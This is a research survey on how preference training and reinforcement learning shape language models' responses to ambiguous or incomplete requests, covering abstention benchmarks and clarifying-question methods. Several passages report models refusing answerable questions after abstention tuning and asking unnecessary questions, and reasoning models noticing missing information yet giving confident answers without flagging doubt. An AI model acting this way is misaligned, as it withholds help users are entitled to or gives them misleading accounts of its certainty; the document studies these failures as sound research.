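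Adding another answer to the set can change the order of the covering and soccer answers, even if no rater changes their mind about either one. Suppose every rater scores a clarifying question 0.3. All of them prefer the covering answer to it, but only 60% prefer the soccer answer to it. The covering answer's count rises to 0.63 and the soccer answer's to 0.58, so the covering answer now leads.

This would help the covering answer only if raters saw enough clarifying questions, but they mostly compare answers that the instruction-tuned model wrote. If each answer appears in comparisons as often as that model writes it, the soccer answer wins 54% of its comparisons on average and the covering answer wins 49%.

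A better way of fitting the reward model would not solve this, because Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average satisfaction from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The football example shows why. If the covering answer were so muddled that everyone scored it 0.1, it would still lose to the soccer answer among people who meant soccer and beat it among everyone else. All the comparisons between the three answers would stay the same, but the covering answer would now be the worst of the three on average.

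Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that pooled comparisons give the right ranking when the hidden context affects every answer's score in the same random way. That condition is plausible when raters are merely careless. It fails for requests with two readings because the intended reading completely changes the score of an answer that guesses one reading but hardly changes the score of an answer that covers both.

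Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions assistant whose users are mostly from wealthier families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so their comparisons teach the assistant to mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but students who need the grant lose a great deal. Average satisfaction is not always a better guide than these comparisons, though, and the researchers warn that it could be dangerous to cater to the people with the most extreme preferences.

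Borda counts also give raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the American football raters in the three-answer case pretended to prefer the covering answer to their own, the covering answer's count would rise to 0.63 and it would beat the soccer answer. These raters would then get an answer they value at 0.8 instead of one they value at 0. Hired raters have little reason to do this, but users who compare replies to their own requests might.

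### Learning a spread of scores

The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. In one version it predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the loss when raters prefer answer *a* to answer *b* is

$$-\log\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide spread tells developers that people who judged the answer may have been judging it by different standards. Another version predicts a probability for each of several fixed scores.

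The researchers tested both versions on a public dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. Neither version had labels showing which criterion a rater had used, but the first still detected the mixture. It attributed 89% of the variation in scores to the answers themselves when trained on the helpfulness data alone, 77% when trained on the harmlessness data alone, and 53% when trained on both.

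They then tested prompts meant to trick a model into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. Predicting a range of scores did not help by itself, and the version with fixed scores did worse, at 32%. But when they judged each answer by the low end of its predicted range, the figure fell to 13%. Accuracy on ordinary judgements of helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model.

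Judging by the low end would also favour the covering answer to the football question, since it scores 0.8 with everyone, while each guess scores 0 with some people. But it would also favour the muddled covering answer, because 0.1 is better than 0. A developer who applied this rule everywhere might get an assistant that never badly disappoints anyone but seldom gives a direct answer. It would be safer to treat a wide spread of scores as a sign that the request needs attention. The experiments mixed two labelling goals, not two readings of a request, so they do not show how well the method would find vague requests.

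### Whether preference training can add anything to imitation

The football example suggests that preference training can promote a good answer that demonstrators rarely gave. A result from information theory seems to cast doubt on how much reinforcement learning contributes to this. A reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and generating new answers for it to score adds none. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* why developers nevertheless get better results by training a reward model first than by fitting the language model directly to the comparisons, as DPO does.

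The paper proves that the two routes lead to the same model under ideal conditions. The main condition is that the reward model and the language model can represent exactly the same preferences. Both must also be optimised perfectly. Both routes in the proof use human comparisons, so it doesn't show that imitation is as good as RLHF, though the title might suggest it does.

Only one of their theorems concerns demonstrations. It covers a variant of the SPIN method, which treats each demonstration as the winner of a comparison with an answer the model has just written. On average, this changes the model exactly as ordinary instruction tuning does, so the comparison adds nothing in this case. In the football example, the useful addition is the raters' judgement that giving both results is better than most demonstrators' guesses.

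In practice, training with a reward model still works better than training directly on the comparisons. Swamy and colleagues trained two versions of a summarisation model from the same starting point, with the same comparisons and DPO loss. One learned only from the original pairs. For the other, a reward model ranked 25 new summaries per post, and the best and worst became a new training pair. GPT-4o preferred the second version's summaries by 10 to 12 percentage points across the amounts of data the researchers tested.

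The favoured explanation is that judging a summary is easier than writing one. A reward model can then learn a fairly simple rule from limited data, and reinforcement learning only has to search for answers that satisfy it. Two further experiments support this. When the summaries were only two words long, which made writing about as easy as judging, reinforcement learning's advantage shrank to about one point. It vanished when the score measured word overlap with a reference summary, which makes judging as hard as writing because it requires knowing the reference. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely helped, which is evidence against the idea that extra samples are useful in themselves.

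If this explanation is right, preference training should be better at teaching a model to cover both readings of a vague request than at improving its guesses about which one the user meant. A reward model can easily learn to recognise that an answer gives both football results, but not which sport a particular user meant, because the request does not contain that information. Swamy and colleagues also predict a larger advantage for conversations with several turns, which would include those with clarifying questions, but they did not test this.

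Other researchers stress that the two methods are closely related. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes imitation as a special case of reinforcement learning in which a model earns a reward only for reproducing the demonstration. Imitation can also produce the same result as reinforcement learning. A developer could collect many answers to the football question from the instruction-tuned model, weight each one by exp(reward/β) and train a model to imitate the weighted collection. That model would learn the percentages in the table above.

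Imitation can therefore reach the same result if someone supplies the right examples in the right proportions. Experiments outside preference training support this. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that imitation matched or beat reinforcement learning on decision-making tasks once the training prompts were varied enough. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reports that the source and amount of the examples explain much of the gap that others have attributed to the training method. But the weights in the football example came from the rewards. Without some judgement of the answers, a developer would not know which ones to weight more heavily.

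### Why preference training narrows the range of answers

In the football example, the share of American football answers fell from 38% to 6%. One common explanation is that the two methods measure error in opposite directions. Lambert shows that imitation minimises the divergence from the target to the model, averaged over the demonstrations, while RLHF minimises the divergence from the model to the target π*, averaged over the model's own answers. If a model always answers for soccer, every American football demonstration gives it an infinite imitation loss. Measured in the other direction, the same model's divergence from the optimum in the table is only 0.48, because the average leaves out answers the model never writes.

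The direction of the drift penalty can't be the whole explanation, because the optimum itself is narrower than the starting model. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen et al., 2026) makes this argument in general. It finds that when the penalty is weak, or several answers earn equal rewards, the target tends to be concentrated whichever direction the penalty uses. Under the formula, if the covering answer and the clarifying question earned the same reward, training would preserve their starting ratio of four to one instead of evening it out.

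Stronger rewards make the narrowing more severe. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that a fixed drift penalty cannot prevent it in training with checkable answers, because nearly all the probability goes to the best strategy if its lead in reward is large enough relative to β. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the problem to maximising average reward rather than to a model's failure to explore. Lambert adds that the developers of many reasoning models have removed the drift penalty. Without it, if an automatic check accepted only the soccer result, the ideal model would never mention American football.

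Raters can also push a model towards conventional answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that they favour answers that were already likely under the untuned model, even when the alternatives are equally correct. A perfectly accurate reward model would learn this preference, and more data would not remove it. Imitation has no built-in tendency of this kind. In the paper's experiments, models trained on demonstrations were sometimes less varied than the target data and sometimes more varied.

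When a request is vague, the harm from narrowing depends on which answer becomes dominant. If that answer covers both readings, narrowing is an improvement. If it assumes soccer, someone who meant American football will get the wrong answer however often they repeat the question, whereas the original model would have given the right one about two times in five. Developers also lose a warning sign, because different answers to the same question suggest that it may have more than one reading.

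The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several ways to preserve variety. Verbalized Sampling has a model write several plausible responses with their probabilities. For the football question, this could produce both readings and an estimate of how common each is. DivPO selects training data to keep rare but good answers, which could preserve the occasional clarifying question, provided the reward model scores it as a good answer.

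## How each training stage changes answers to underspecified questions

The football calculations show what each objective rewards in principle. Measuring what each training stage does in practice requires copies of one model saved after each stage. The developers of Tülu 3 published such copies, and *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested them on questions that have no definite answer as asked.

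### What AbstentionBench counts

AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions. Some of the questions have a definite answer. The others fall into six groups:

- Answer unknown: nobody knows yet, as with the host of the 2050 Olympics.
- False premise: the question assumes something untrue, such as that George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*.
- Stale: the answer may have changed since the model's training.
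- Subjective: the answer depends on a point of view, as with the most innovative living inventor.
- Underspecified context: the text that comes with the question lacks a necessary fact. One item mentions that a college counsellor advised Betty and James, then asks who wants to major in science or engineering.
- Underspecified intent: the question itself leaves open what the user means, as in "when is the last time we missed the ncaa tournament?", which names no team.

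Vague requests belong in the last group. Questions with underspecified context are mostly clear tasks with inadequate inputs, such as the pronoun puzzle about the nurse and the doctor's phone. Some are closer to vague requests because the person asking could supply what is missing, such as a crucial number in a maths problem or the patient's details in a medical question. Of the benchmark's 30 datasets and subsets, 12 test underspecified context and only three test underspecified intent. One of those three consists of incomprehensible prompts such as "doable computer circle forest".

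Kirichenko and colleagues count a model as abstaining if it admits ignorance, adds a serious caveat, asks a clarifying question or answers the question under several interpretations. Their main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. A model can therefore score higher without asking more clarifying questions.

Another model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, judges whether each response counts as an abstention. It agreed with human labels 88% of the time on a sample of responses from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, and it missed 17% of the real abstentions. The sample left out the maths and science questions, so the judge's accuracy on those is less certain. The judge was also told whether the model should have abstained, which could have biased its decisions in unclear cases.

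### Tülu 3 after each stage

Tülu 3 starts from an untuned Llama 3.1 model. Its developers applied instruction tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on maths problems and instructions that a program can check. The table shows average abstention on unanswerable questions and average accuracy on answerable ones, in per cent.

| Stage | 8B abstention | 8B accuracy | 70B abstention | 70B accuracy |
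|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 44 | 42 | 49 | 50 |
| Instruction tuning | 43 | 65 | 57 | 70 |
| DPO | 53 | 74 | 67 | 79 |
| Checkable answers | 51 | 75 | 66 | 79 |

Instruction tuning raised the smaller model's accuracy by 23 points but did not improve its abstention. In the larger model, it raised accuracy by 20 points and abstention by eight. These results fit the first half of the common claim, that imitation helps most with clear-cut questions. The DPO results fit the second half less well. DPO raised abstention by ten points at both sizes, but it also raised accuracy by nine, so it improved both about equally instead of closing the gap between them. However, points of abstention and accuracy are not strictly comparable, and the averages combine all six groups.

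Within the groups, abstention mostly rose during instruction tuning and DPO. The exception was underspecified context, where abstention dropped sharply during instruction tuning and ended below the untuned model's level. The 70B model showed a similar pattern. Abstention rose for underspecified intent, so handling of vague requests in the strict sense seems to have improved. That result is less certain, however, because Tülu's training data included examples from CoCoNot, which also supplied the incomprehensible prompts, an overlap that Kirichenko and colleagues acknowledge.

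The untuned model is also an imperfect baseline, because some of the responses the judge counted as abstentions may have been rambling continuations that never reached an answer. If so, part of the drop in abstentions on underspecified context came from the model learning to answer at all. This problem doesn't affect comparisons between the later stages.

*OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes the version of the Tülu 3 recipe used for another open model, OLMo 2. GPT-4o scored each answer for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following, and the answer with the highest average became the preferred one. The gain from DPO therefore did not come directly from human raters. A caveat about missing information can raise two of the four scores, while a rater who picks the more helpful answer might penalise it. The broad definition of abstention also explains how DPO could raise the abstention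 score even though Shaikh and colleagues found that follow-up questions became rarer under DPO.

Preference training may also make models more confident. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) compared models before and after preference training in four open recipes. Overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose in all four, by 0.093 on average, with almost no change in accuracy. These questions tested knowledge and included all the necessary information, so the result doesn't contradict the gain on AbstentionBench. But it suggests that a model can learn to write more caveats without getting better at judging when it might be wrong.

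Training on checkable answers lowered abstention by two points in the smaller model and one in the larger. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding clear-cut correctness affects how a model handles uncertain questions. On its own, such a small change in one family of models would be weak evidence.

### Missing examples as the cause

Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the drop on underspecified context occurs because Tülu's training data contain few prompts of this kind. This agrees with the view that examples matter more than the method, but the researchers inferred it from the make-up of the data and did not test it.

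To test this explanation, researchers would train two copies of the untuned model on the same number of demonstrations. For the first copy, they would remove a necessary fact from a small share of the problems, and the demonstrations for those problems would point out what is missing. The second copy's problems would all be complete. A third copy could be trained on the same number of refusals on other subjects, to show whether any practice at declining has the same effect. If the explanation is right, the first copy should avoid most of the drop and the third should not.

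Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, ran a similar experiment for training on checkable answers. They trained four models on about 40,000 answerable competition maths problems and told the models to reply "I don't know" when they didn't know. After training, all four models refused unanswerable problems less often. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct's refusal rate fell from 30% to 8% on a set of word problems written by people.

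The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with versions that another model had made unanswerable, for example by deleting a number. After this training, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refused 79%, up from zero. The training also modestly reduced accuracy on answerable problems. For example, Qwen's accuracy on grade-school maths fell from 90% to 85%.

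The reward explains both results. A correct answer to an answerable problem earns 1, a refusal of an unanswerable one earns 1, and everything else earns 0. Let *q* be the chance that a problem is unanswerable, as far as the model can tell, and *p* the chance that the model solves it if it is answerable. Answering then earns $(1-q)p$ on average and refusing earns *q*, so refusing pays when

$$q > \frac{p}{1+p}.$$

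If the training set contains only answerable problems, refusing never brings a reward, and training removes it. If 10% are unanswerable and the model cannot tell which, refusing brings more reward than answering only when *p*, the model's chance of solving an answerable problem, is below 0.11. A model that solves half the answerable problems should refuse only when it is at least 33% sure that information is missing, so it gets more reward if it learns to recognise when that is the case. A small maths model (1.5 billion parameters) learned almost nothing from the 10% mix, but refused about 90% of unanswerable problems when the share was 30%.

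This is good evidence that the choice of training problems, rather than reinforcement learning itself, determines whether a model learns to refuse. The evidence that this learning extends beyond maths is weaker. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct also refused 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, but the researchers did not test it on answerable factual questions, so it may have begun to refuse those too. They also accepted only the exact words "I don't know", so a model that asked for the missing number would have failed.

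### Reasoning models

Developers train reasoning models to write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of these models with the instruction-tuned models they were built on. DeepSeek R1 Distill abstained on 46% of unanswerable questions, compared with 66% for Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 abstained on 43%, compared with 71% for Qwen2.5 32B. The paper reports an average drop of 24%, which means 24 percentage points, or about a third of the starting level. Abstention also fell in maths and science, the subjects reasoning training concentrates on.

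The developers of both models used imitation, training an existing model on reasoning that another model had written, although people often cite this result as evidence about reinforcement learning. R1, the source of DeepSeek's demonstrations, had been trained on checkable answers, so the imitating models may have picked up its habits. The test procedure could also have widened the gap. Kirichenko and colleagues ended s1.1's reasoning by inserting the words "Final Answer:", which encourages a definite answer. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model that they tested without this step, abstained on 66% of questions, close to GPT-4o's 69%.

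Letting s1.1 reason for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512 improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed flat or fell. Raising o1's reasoning effort had no consistent effect.

Newer models show a similar weakness. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and instruction-tuned versions of models from six families, including Qwen3 and OLMo 3.1. Although the prompt warned the models that information might be missing, the reasoning versions were worse at abstaining than at answering, while the instruction-tuned versions were better at abstaining. This result came from four of the six pairs. The reasoning models also abstained less reliably than 83 people who judged whether similar questions were answerable. People spent about as long on the unanswerable questions as on the others,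 whereas the models tended to write more on the unanswerable ones.

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, measured the effect of reinforcement learning directly. They took 274 reasoning problems and removed a premise from each or made it vague. In one, a student answers all ten questions in a contest and scores 29, and the model must work out how many she got right without being told how many points a right answer gains or a wrong one loses. A response scores 0 if it invents the missing fact without saying so, 25 if it states an assumption, 50 if it declines to answer, 75 if it gives a formula with the unknown as a variable, and 100 if it asks for the missing fact. The table gives average scores.

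| Training | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.8 | 29.2 | 3.3 |
| Answerable problems only | 8.7 | 5.3 | 6.2 |
| Unanswerable problems added, reward for "I don't know" | 48.7 | 49.4 | 51.3 |
| Unanswerable problems added, highest reward for asking | 51.7 | 57.2 | 53.6 |

Training only on answerable problems greatly lowered the scores of both Qwen models. Llama's score rose slightly, but it started near zero. Unlike Llama, the Qwen models had first gone through supervised training on the researchers' synthetic data. The reinforcement learning had no penalty to limit how far the models drifted from their starting points.

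The effect of answer-only training depended on the prompt. When Tong and colleagues told Qwen3 8B to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know, it refused 74% of unanswerable word problems after training, compared with 73% before. Without that instruction, its score on the same problems fell from 33.5 to 8.8. The model could still decline when instructed to, but it had largely stopped pointing out gaps unprompted. Song and colleagues gave a similar instruction and saw refusals collapse, so the damage seems to vary with the starting model. Users rarely add such an instruction, so the unprompted behaviour matters more.

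### Answering after finding the gap

Reasoning models often write in their steps that something is missing. AbstentionBench includes a problem about how fast the top of a ladder slides down a wall, with the ladder's length and speed deleted. The model s1.1 wrote in its reasoning that the problem gave no length and that the user might have forgotten it. It then tried several lengths, worked backwards from the multiple-choice options and answered 6√2 metres per second, without mentioning any doubt in its final answer.

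In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often models notice that a question lacks information and how often they abstain. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B identified the missing information in its reasoning on 45.3% of underspecified questions but abstained on only 18.6%. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, the figures were 52.9% and 21.1%. When these models found a gap, they still answered more than half the time. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that reasoning models usually identify what is missing within the first quarter of their reasoning.

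Some models also represent this information internally without stating it in their output. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, studied five reasoning models on unanswerable maths problems. They trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activations to predict whether a problem was answerable. Its accuracy rose during the reasoning and exceeded 80% for most models by the end. A language model had rewritten the problems to make them unanswerable, so the classifier may have partly detected traces of that editing.

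The researchers also interrupted the models' reasoning and asked for an immediate answer. Many runs that ended in a wrong answer, or didn't finish within the 10,000-token limit, gave a correct "I don't know" when interrupted at some point. The researchers then asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and the models often could. That request reveals that the problem is faulty, so the explanations are weaker evidence than the classifier's results.

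In these studies, much of the failure occurs after the model finds a gap in the request, when it should tell the user about it. Su and Cardie similarly found models that could classify a question as ambiguous but rarely asked about it. Rewarding the final response during training may therefore bring out an ability the model already has.

### Training a model to act on the gap

When Gu and colleagues prompted the DeepSeek model to check for missing information before solving a problem, its abstention rate rose from 18.6% to 52.7%. Reinforcement learning on a mixture of complete and incomplete problems produced the same rate. Their own method trains the model to begin by stating whether the question is answerable, and to stop immediately if it isn't. This raised the abstention rate to 88.5% in DeepSeek and 72.4% in Qwen. Both models then abstained almost every time they found a gap, so nearly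 all the remaining failures came from gaps they missed. However, accuracy on complete questions fell from 91.8% to 86.8% in DeepSeek and from 97.5% to 93.4% in Qwen.

Tsvilodub and colleagues instead penalised reasoning that continues after the model has worked out whether anything is missing. This improved abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened the reasoning by 44%, while the models kept their ability to answer complete questions. Liu and colleagues used a classifier to monitor the model's activations as it reasoned, and encouraged it to abstain when the classifier indicated a faulty problem. Without changing any weights, this raised abstention on one test set from 17–54% to 61–78%.

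These repairs can make a model too cautious. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models tuned for abstention on questions answered using retrieved documents. Tuning raised one 3-billion-parameter model's rate of correct abstention from 35.7% to 89.3%, but the tuned model attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. The model it was built on answered 43.2% of the declined questions correctly, so many of the refusals deprived users of a correct answer. *Abstain-R1* (2026), a model trained to decline and then ask a question or name what is missing, scored 44.9% overall in the same tests, compared with 49.1% for the model it started from.

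Declining is also a poor response to most vague requests, but it is hard to train a model to do better. In the table from Tong and colleagues, a model that declined every time would score 50, and their best result was 57.2. During training, refusals appeared early, while questions and conditional answers increased only gradually. The reward also penalises stating an assumption, which is often the most convenient response when a request leaves out something minor.

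Most of the training problems in these studies are maths or logic problems with one essential fact removed. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that such edits may not capture the messier gaps in real requests. A maths problem missing a number has an obvious gap, whereas a request for a business plan leaves dozens of details open, most of which the model doesn't need to ask about. Tong and colleagues' reward also scores each clarifying question before any user has replied to it.

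## Collecting feedback so that a good question is rewarded

If preference training discourages clarifying questions because raters judge one reply at a time, developers may be able to keep the method by letting each exchange finish before anyone scores it. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, tested this idea on short factual questions. One of their examples is "Who is the highest paid football player?" GPT-4 answered with soccer players and Gemini with an American football quarterback, and neither asked which sport the user meant.

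### Scoring a question by the answers it leads to

Their method scores a first reply by what happens to several users who typed the same words but meant different things:

1. The model writes several possible first replies.
2. If a reply is a clarifying question, a simulated user for each reading answers it. One might say "soccer" and another "American football".
3. The model gives each simulated user a final answer.
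4. The first reply earns the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted.
5. DPO trains the model to favour the higher-scoring reply in each pair.

With *k* users, the score is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i],$$

where $y_i$ is the answer user *i* wanted, $\hat{y}_i$ is the answer they got, and each term is 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. A direct answer is the same for everyone. With one user for each sport, a guess scores 0.5 and a good question scores 1. Ties go to the direct answer, so a question has to serve more users than a guess does.

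The simulated users came from a public set of search questions that several people had answered. Each distinct answer became one user, even if few real people would want that answer. The score can therefore favour asking a clarifying question even when nearly everyone means the same thing. Human raters could answer the clarifying questions instead of simulated users, but the researchers did not try this.

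### What the later turn adds

The researchers trained three small models to imitate clarifying questions written by GPT-4, then applied DPO. They tested the models on 1,960 questions from AmbigQA, of which 1,172 were ambiguous and had 3.7 correct answers on average. GPT-4 simulated the users. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and fall when a model gives wrong answers or misses right ones.

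| Training | Llama 2, clear | Llama 2, ambiguous | Llama 3, clear | Llama 3, ambiguous | Gemma, clear | Gemma, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, always answers | 25.4 | 16.8 | 31.2 | 19.2 | 26.1 | 16.8 |
| Imitation, always asks | 31.0 | 21.6 | 37.6 | 26.5 | 35.7 | 23.6 |
| Then ordinary preferences | 31.0 | 25.7 | 36.2 | 26.7 | 33.9 | 25.7 |
| Then two-turn preferences | 38.3 | 28.2 | 42.9 | 31.7 | 40.7 | 28.6 |

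Over the whole test, models trained on two-turn preferences scored 4.4 to 5.6 points higher than those trained on ordinary ones, which the paper summarises as 4–5%. Both versions used the same candidate questions and the same DPO loss, so the gain comes from how the researchers ranked the questions. Preference training can evidently teach a model to ask better questions if the preferences reflect what happens after the question is asked.

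The comparison is not entirely direct, though, because the "ordinary preferences" came from Starling, an existing reward model trained on other models' single replies, whereas the two-turn ranking also had access to the correct answers. Looking ahead did not always help, either. Another version simulated the same replies but ranked each question by how probable it made the correct answers. With Llama 2, it scored 27.2 overall, below the 28.3 for ordinary preferences. Because all the candidates in this test were clarifying questions, the result shows that ranking by single-reply scores selects less useful questions, but not that it favours guesses over questions.

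The method helped about as much on clear questions as on ambiguous ones. Compared with imitation, two-turn preferences added 5.0 to 6.6 points on ambiguous questions and 5.0 to 7.3 on clear ones. Zhang, Knox and Choi conclude that asking can help a model find the right answer even when the question is clear. Alternatively, the simulated users may have given hints, because they knew the answer they were supposed to want. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, but a reply can help without naming it. In one training example, a user asks who wrote "Ob-La-Di, Ob-La-Da", and the model asks whether they mean the primary composer or the co-writer. A simulated user who expects "John Lennon" can choose "co-writer", but a real person asking the question may not know that the song had two writers.

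The demonstrations also mattered. Half covered questions that people had marked as ambiguous, and half covered questions to which Llama 2 gave varying answers. Without the second half, Llama 2's overall score after two-turn training fell from 32.8 to 25.9, a drop larger than the gap between the two kinds of preference. Llama 3 and Gemma lost only 1.6 points each.

### Deciding when to ask

The researchers also trained versions that could either ask or answer, and for these versions the preferences did compare questions with direct answers. After two-turn training, Llama 2 asked in 56% of cases and scored 24.3 overall, better than the 21.3 it scored after imitation alone but far below the 32.8 of the version that always asked.

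The paper reports a 3% improvement over existing methods in judging when to ask, but the detailed results are mixed. Llama 2 scored 61.9% on choosing to answer directly when the question was clear and its answer would be right, compared with 60.1% and 57.7% for two earlier methods and 55.4% for random choice. Its choices matched human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, barely more than the 52.1% for random choice. One of the earlier methods reached 59.0%. Some mismatch with the human labels is reasonable, because the training rewards a question only if the model can use the reply.

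The main test also used one model to ask and another to answer, whereas an assistant has to do both. Combining both roles in one model lowered Llama 2's overall score from 32.8 to 28.7 and the other models' scores by about two points.

### Rewarding the effect on a whole conversation

One question and one reply may settle which sport someone means, but a person who wants help with an article may need a longer exchange. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, reward each reply for its estimated effect on the rest of the conversation. If *h* is the conversation so far, *m* the model's reply, *f* the turns that follow and *g* the user's goal, the reward is

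$$\mathrm{MR}(m \mid h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R^{*}(h, m, f \mid g)\big].$$

The reward *R*\* is a score for completing the task plus a judge model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for length. The researchers estimate its average by having GPT-4o-mini play the user and continue the conversation for a few turns in several different ways. They then train Llama 3.1 8B on these rewards with DPO or PPO.

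In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model also converts everything to lower case and removes common words, neither of which the user requested. A score for immediate helpfulness favours this reply because it looks complete. A score for immediate correctness gives zero to this reply, which is wrong, and to a clarifying question, which contains no solution yet. Scoring after two more simulated turns gives the question a much higher reward.

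The longer horizon seems to account for part of the gain. In a test on editing documents, the researchers kept the reward's components but removed the simulated turns. Models trained with them wrote better documents, used fewer words and were more interactive. The training method also mattered. A version that only imitated conversations chosen with the same reward solved 13.5% of maths problems, compared with 12.5% for an untrained model whose prompt encouraged questions. DPO on newly simulated conversations raised the share solved to 16.5%.

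The paper reports average relative gains of 18.5% in task performance and 46.3% in interactivity. In coding, for example, the share of problems solved rose from 11% to 13%. The interactivity gain is less impressive than it sounds because the training reward already included a model's rating of much the same thing.

CollabLLM also learned to ask some unnecessary questions. After training on coding conversations, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions about a text, up from 16%, but also on 28% of clear ones, up from 10%.

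### Separating the decision to ask from what follows

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Clarify*, train a model on pairs of replies that contrast asking with answering. If the right response to a request is a question, the rejected reply is a direct answer, and vice versa. The model also writes its own reply. If it wrongly asks or wrongly answers, its reply becomes the rejected one. If it chooses correctly, a simulated user continues the conversation, and the reply becomes the preferred one only if the final answer is good enough.

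The table shows results on questions about company finances after training on 50 conversations. The first score measures whether the model correctly chose to ask or answer, and the second measures its final answers after it asked.

| Training | Choice to ask or answer | Answers after asking |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 69.0 | 43.5 |
| DPO on a stronger and a weaker model's replies | 59.4 | 35.6 |
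| DPO on pairs that contrast asking and answering | 74.8 | 40.5 |
| The same, with the model's own replies | 81.4 | 50.1 |
| The same, with simulated later turns | 82.2 | 57.2 |

Simulating later turns improved the model's choice between asking and answering by less than one point. Most of the improvement in that choice came from contrasting the two actions and from using the model's own mistakes. Simulating later turns mainly helped the model reach a good answer after asking, adding seven points. A developer who only wants a model to recognise when to ask may therefore not need to simulate conversations, if someone has already labelled which requests need a question. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such labels can be wrong.

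The second row shows that DPO does not help by itself. In those pairs, the preferred reply was whichever came from the larger of two Gemini models, and the result was worse than imitation. Earlier preference training did not cause lasting harm, however. The starting model, Zephyr, had already gone through DPO on UltraFeedback, whose preferred answers contained fewer questions than its rejected ones. After the new training, it still did better than Mistral 7B, the model it was built on, which lacked that earlier training.

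The full method's advantage over imitation shrank with more examples. With 250 conversations, imitation scored 86.9 on the choice to ask or answer, and the full method scored 89.6. On a separate task, writing database queries, the full method was correct 52.3% of the time after training on 250 conversations, while imitation trained on all 14,000 was correct 63.1% of the time. The researchers did not train the full method on the larger set, but the result suggests that the method is mainly useful when examples are scarce.

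### Imitating the questions that worked

Looking ahead can also improve imitation, without any comparisons between replies. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) had a model hold ten conversations about each request with a simulated person whose background the model could not see. GPT-4, which could see the background, wrote an ideal answer. *STaR-GATE* kept the conversation that made this answer most probable, trained the model to imitate the questions it had asked there, and then repeated the process with the improved model.

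After two rounds, GPT-4 rated the trained model's final answers above the original model's on 72% of tasks. Training used the standard imitation loss, so the gain came from using later turns to select better examples.

Better questions explain only part of that gain. When the original model wrote the final answers from the trained model's conversations, its win rate peaked at 57% and fell back to 50% after a third round. The trained model had also learned to use what people told it. This part of the training was essential, because a version that imitated only the questions lost the ability to answer and kept asking questions. Another version, which imitated GPT-4's ideal answers, began to invent details about the user because those answers relied on facts that never came up in the conversation.

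The ideal answers may not be what real people want, either. One simulated person is an astrophysicist who likes sailing and receives mysterious letters. When she asks how to prepare for a job interview, GPT-4 tells her to expect surprising questions, "much like the enigmatic letters you've been receiving". A reward based on such answers encourages a model to ask for personal details whether or not they are relevant.

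### Rewards for recovering missing details

Newer methods use reinforcement learning with rewards that a program or a judge model can check. *SpeakRL* (2025) rewards an agent both for asking at the right time and for asking about the right thing. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, start from the value of the information that a question brings in:

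$$V(a \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h, a, o]\Big] - \max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h].$$

Here *a* is the question, *o* the user's answer, *y* the final result and *U* its value to the user. The first term is the expected value of the best result after hearing the answer, and the second is the highest expected value the model can get without asking. If 60% of people mean soccer, a question that reveals which sport the user means is worth 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, before subtracting anything for the user's time.

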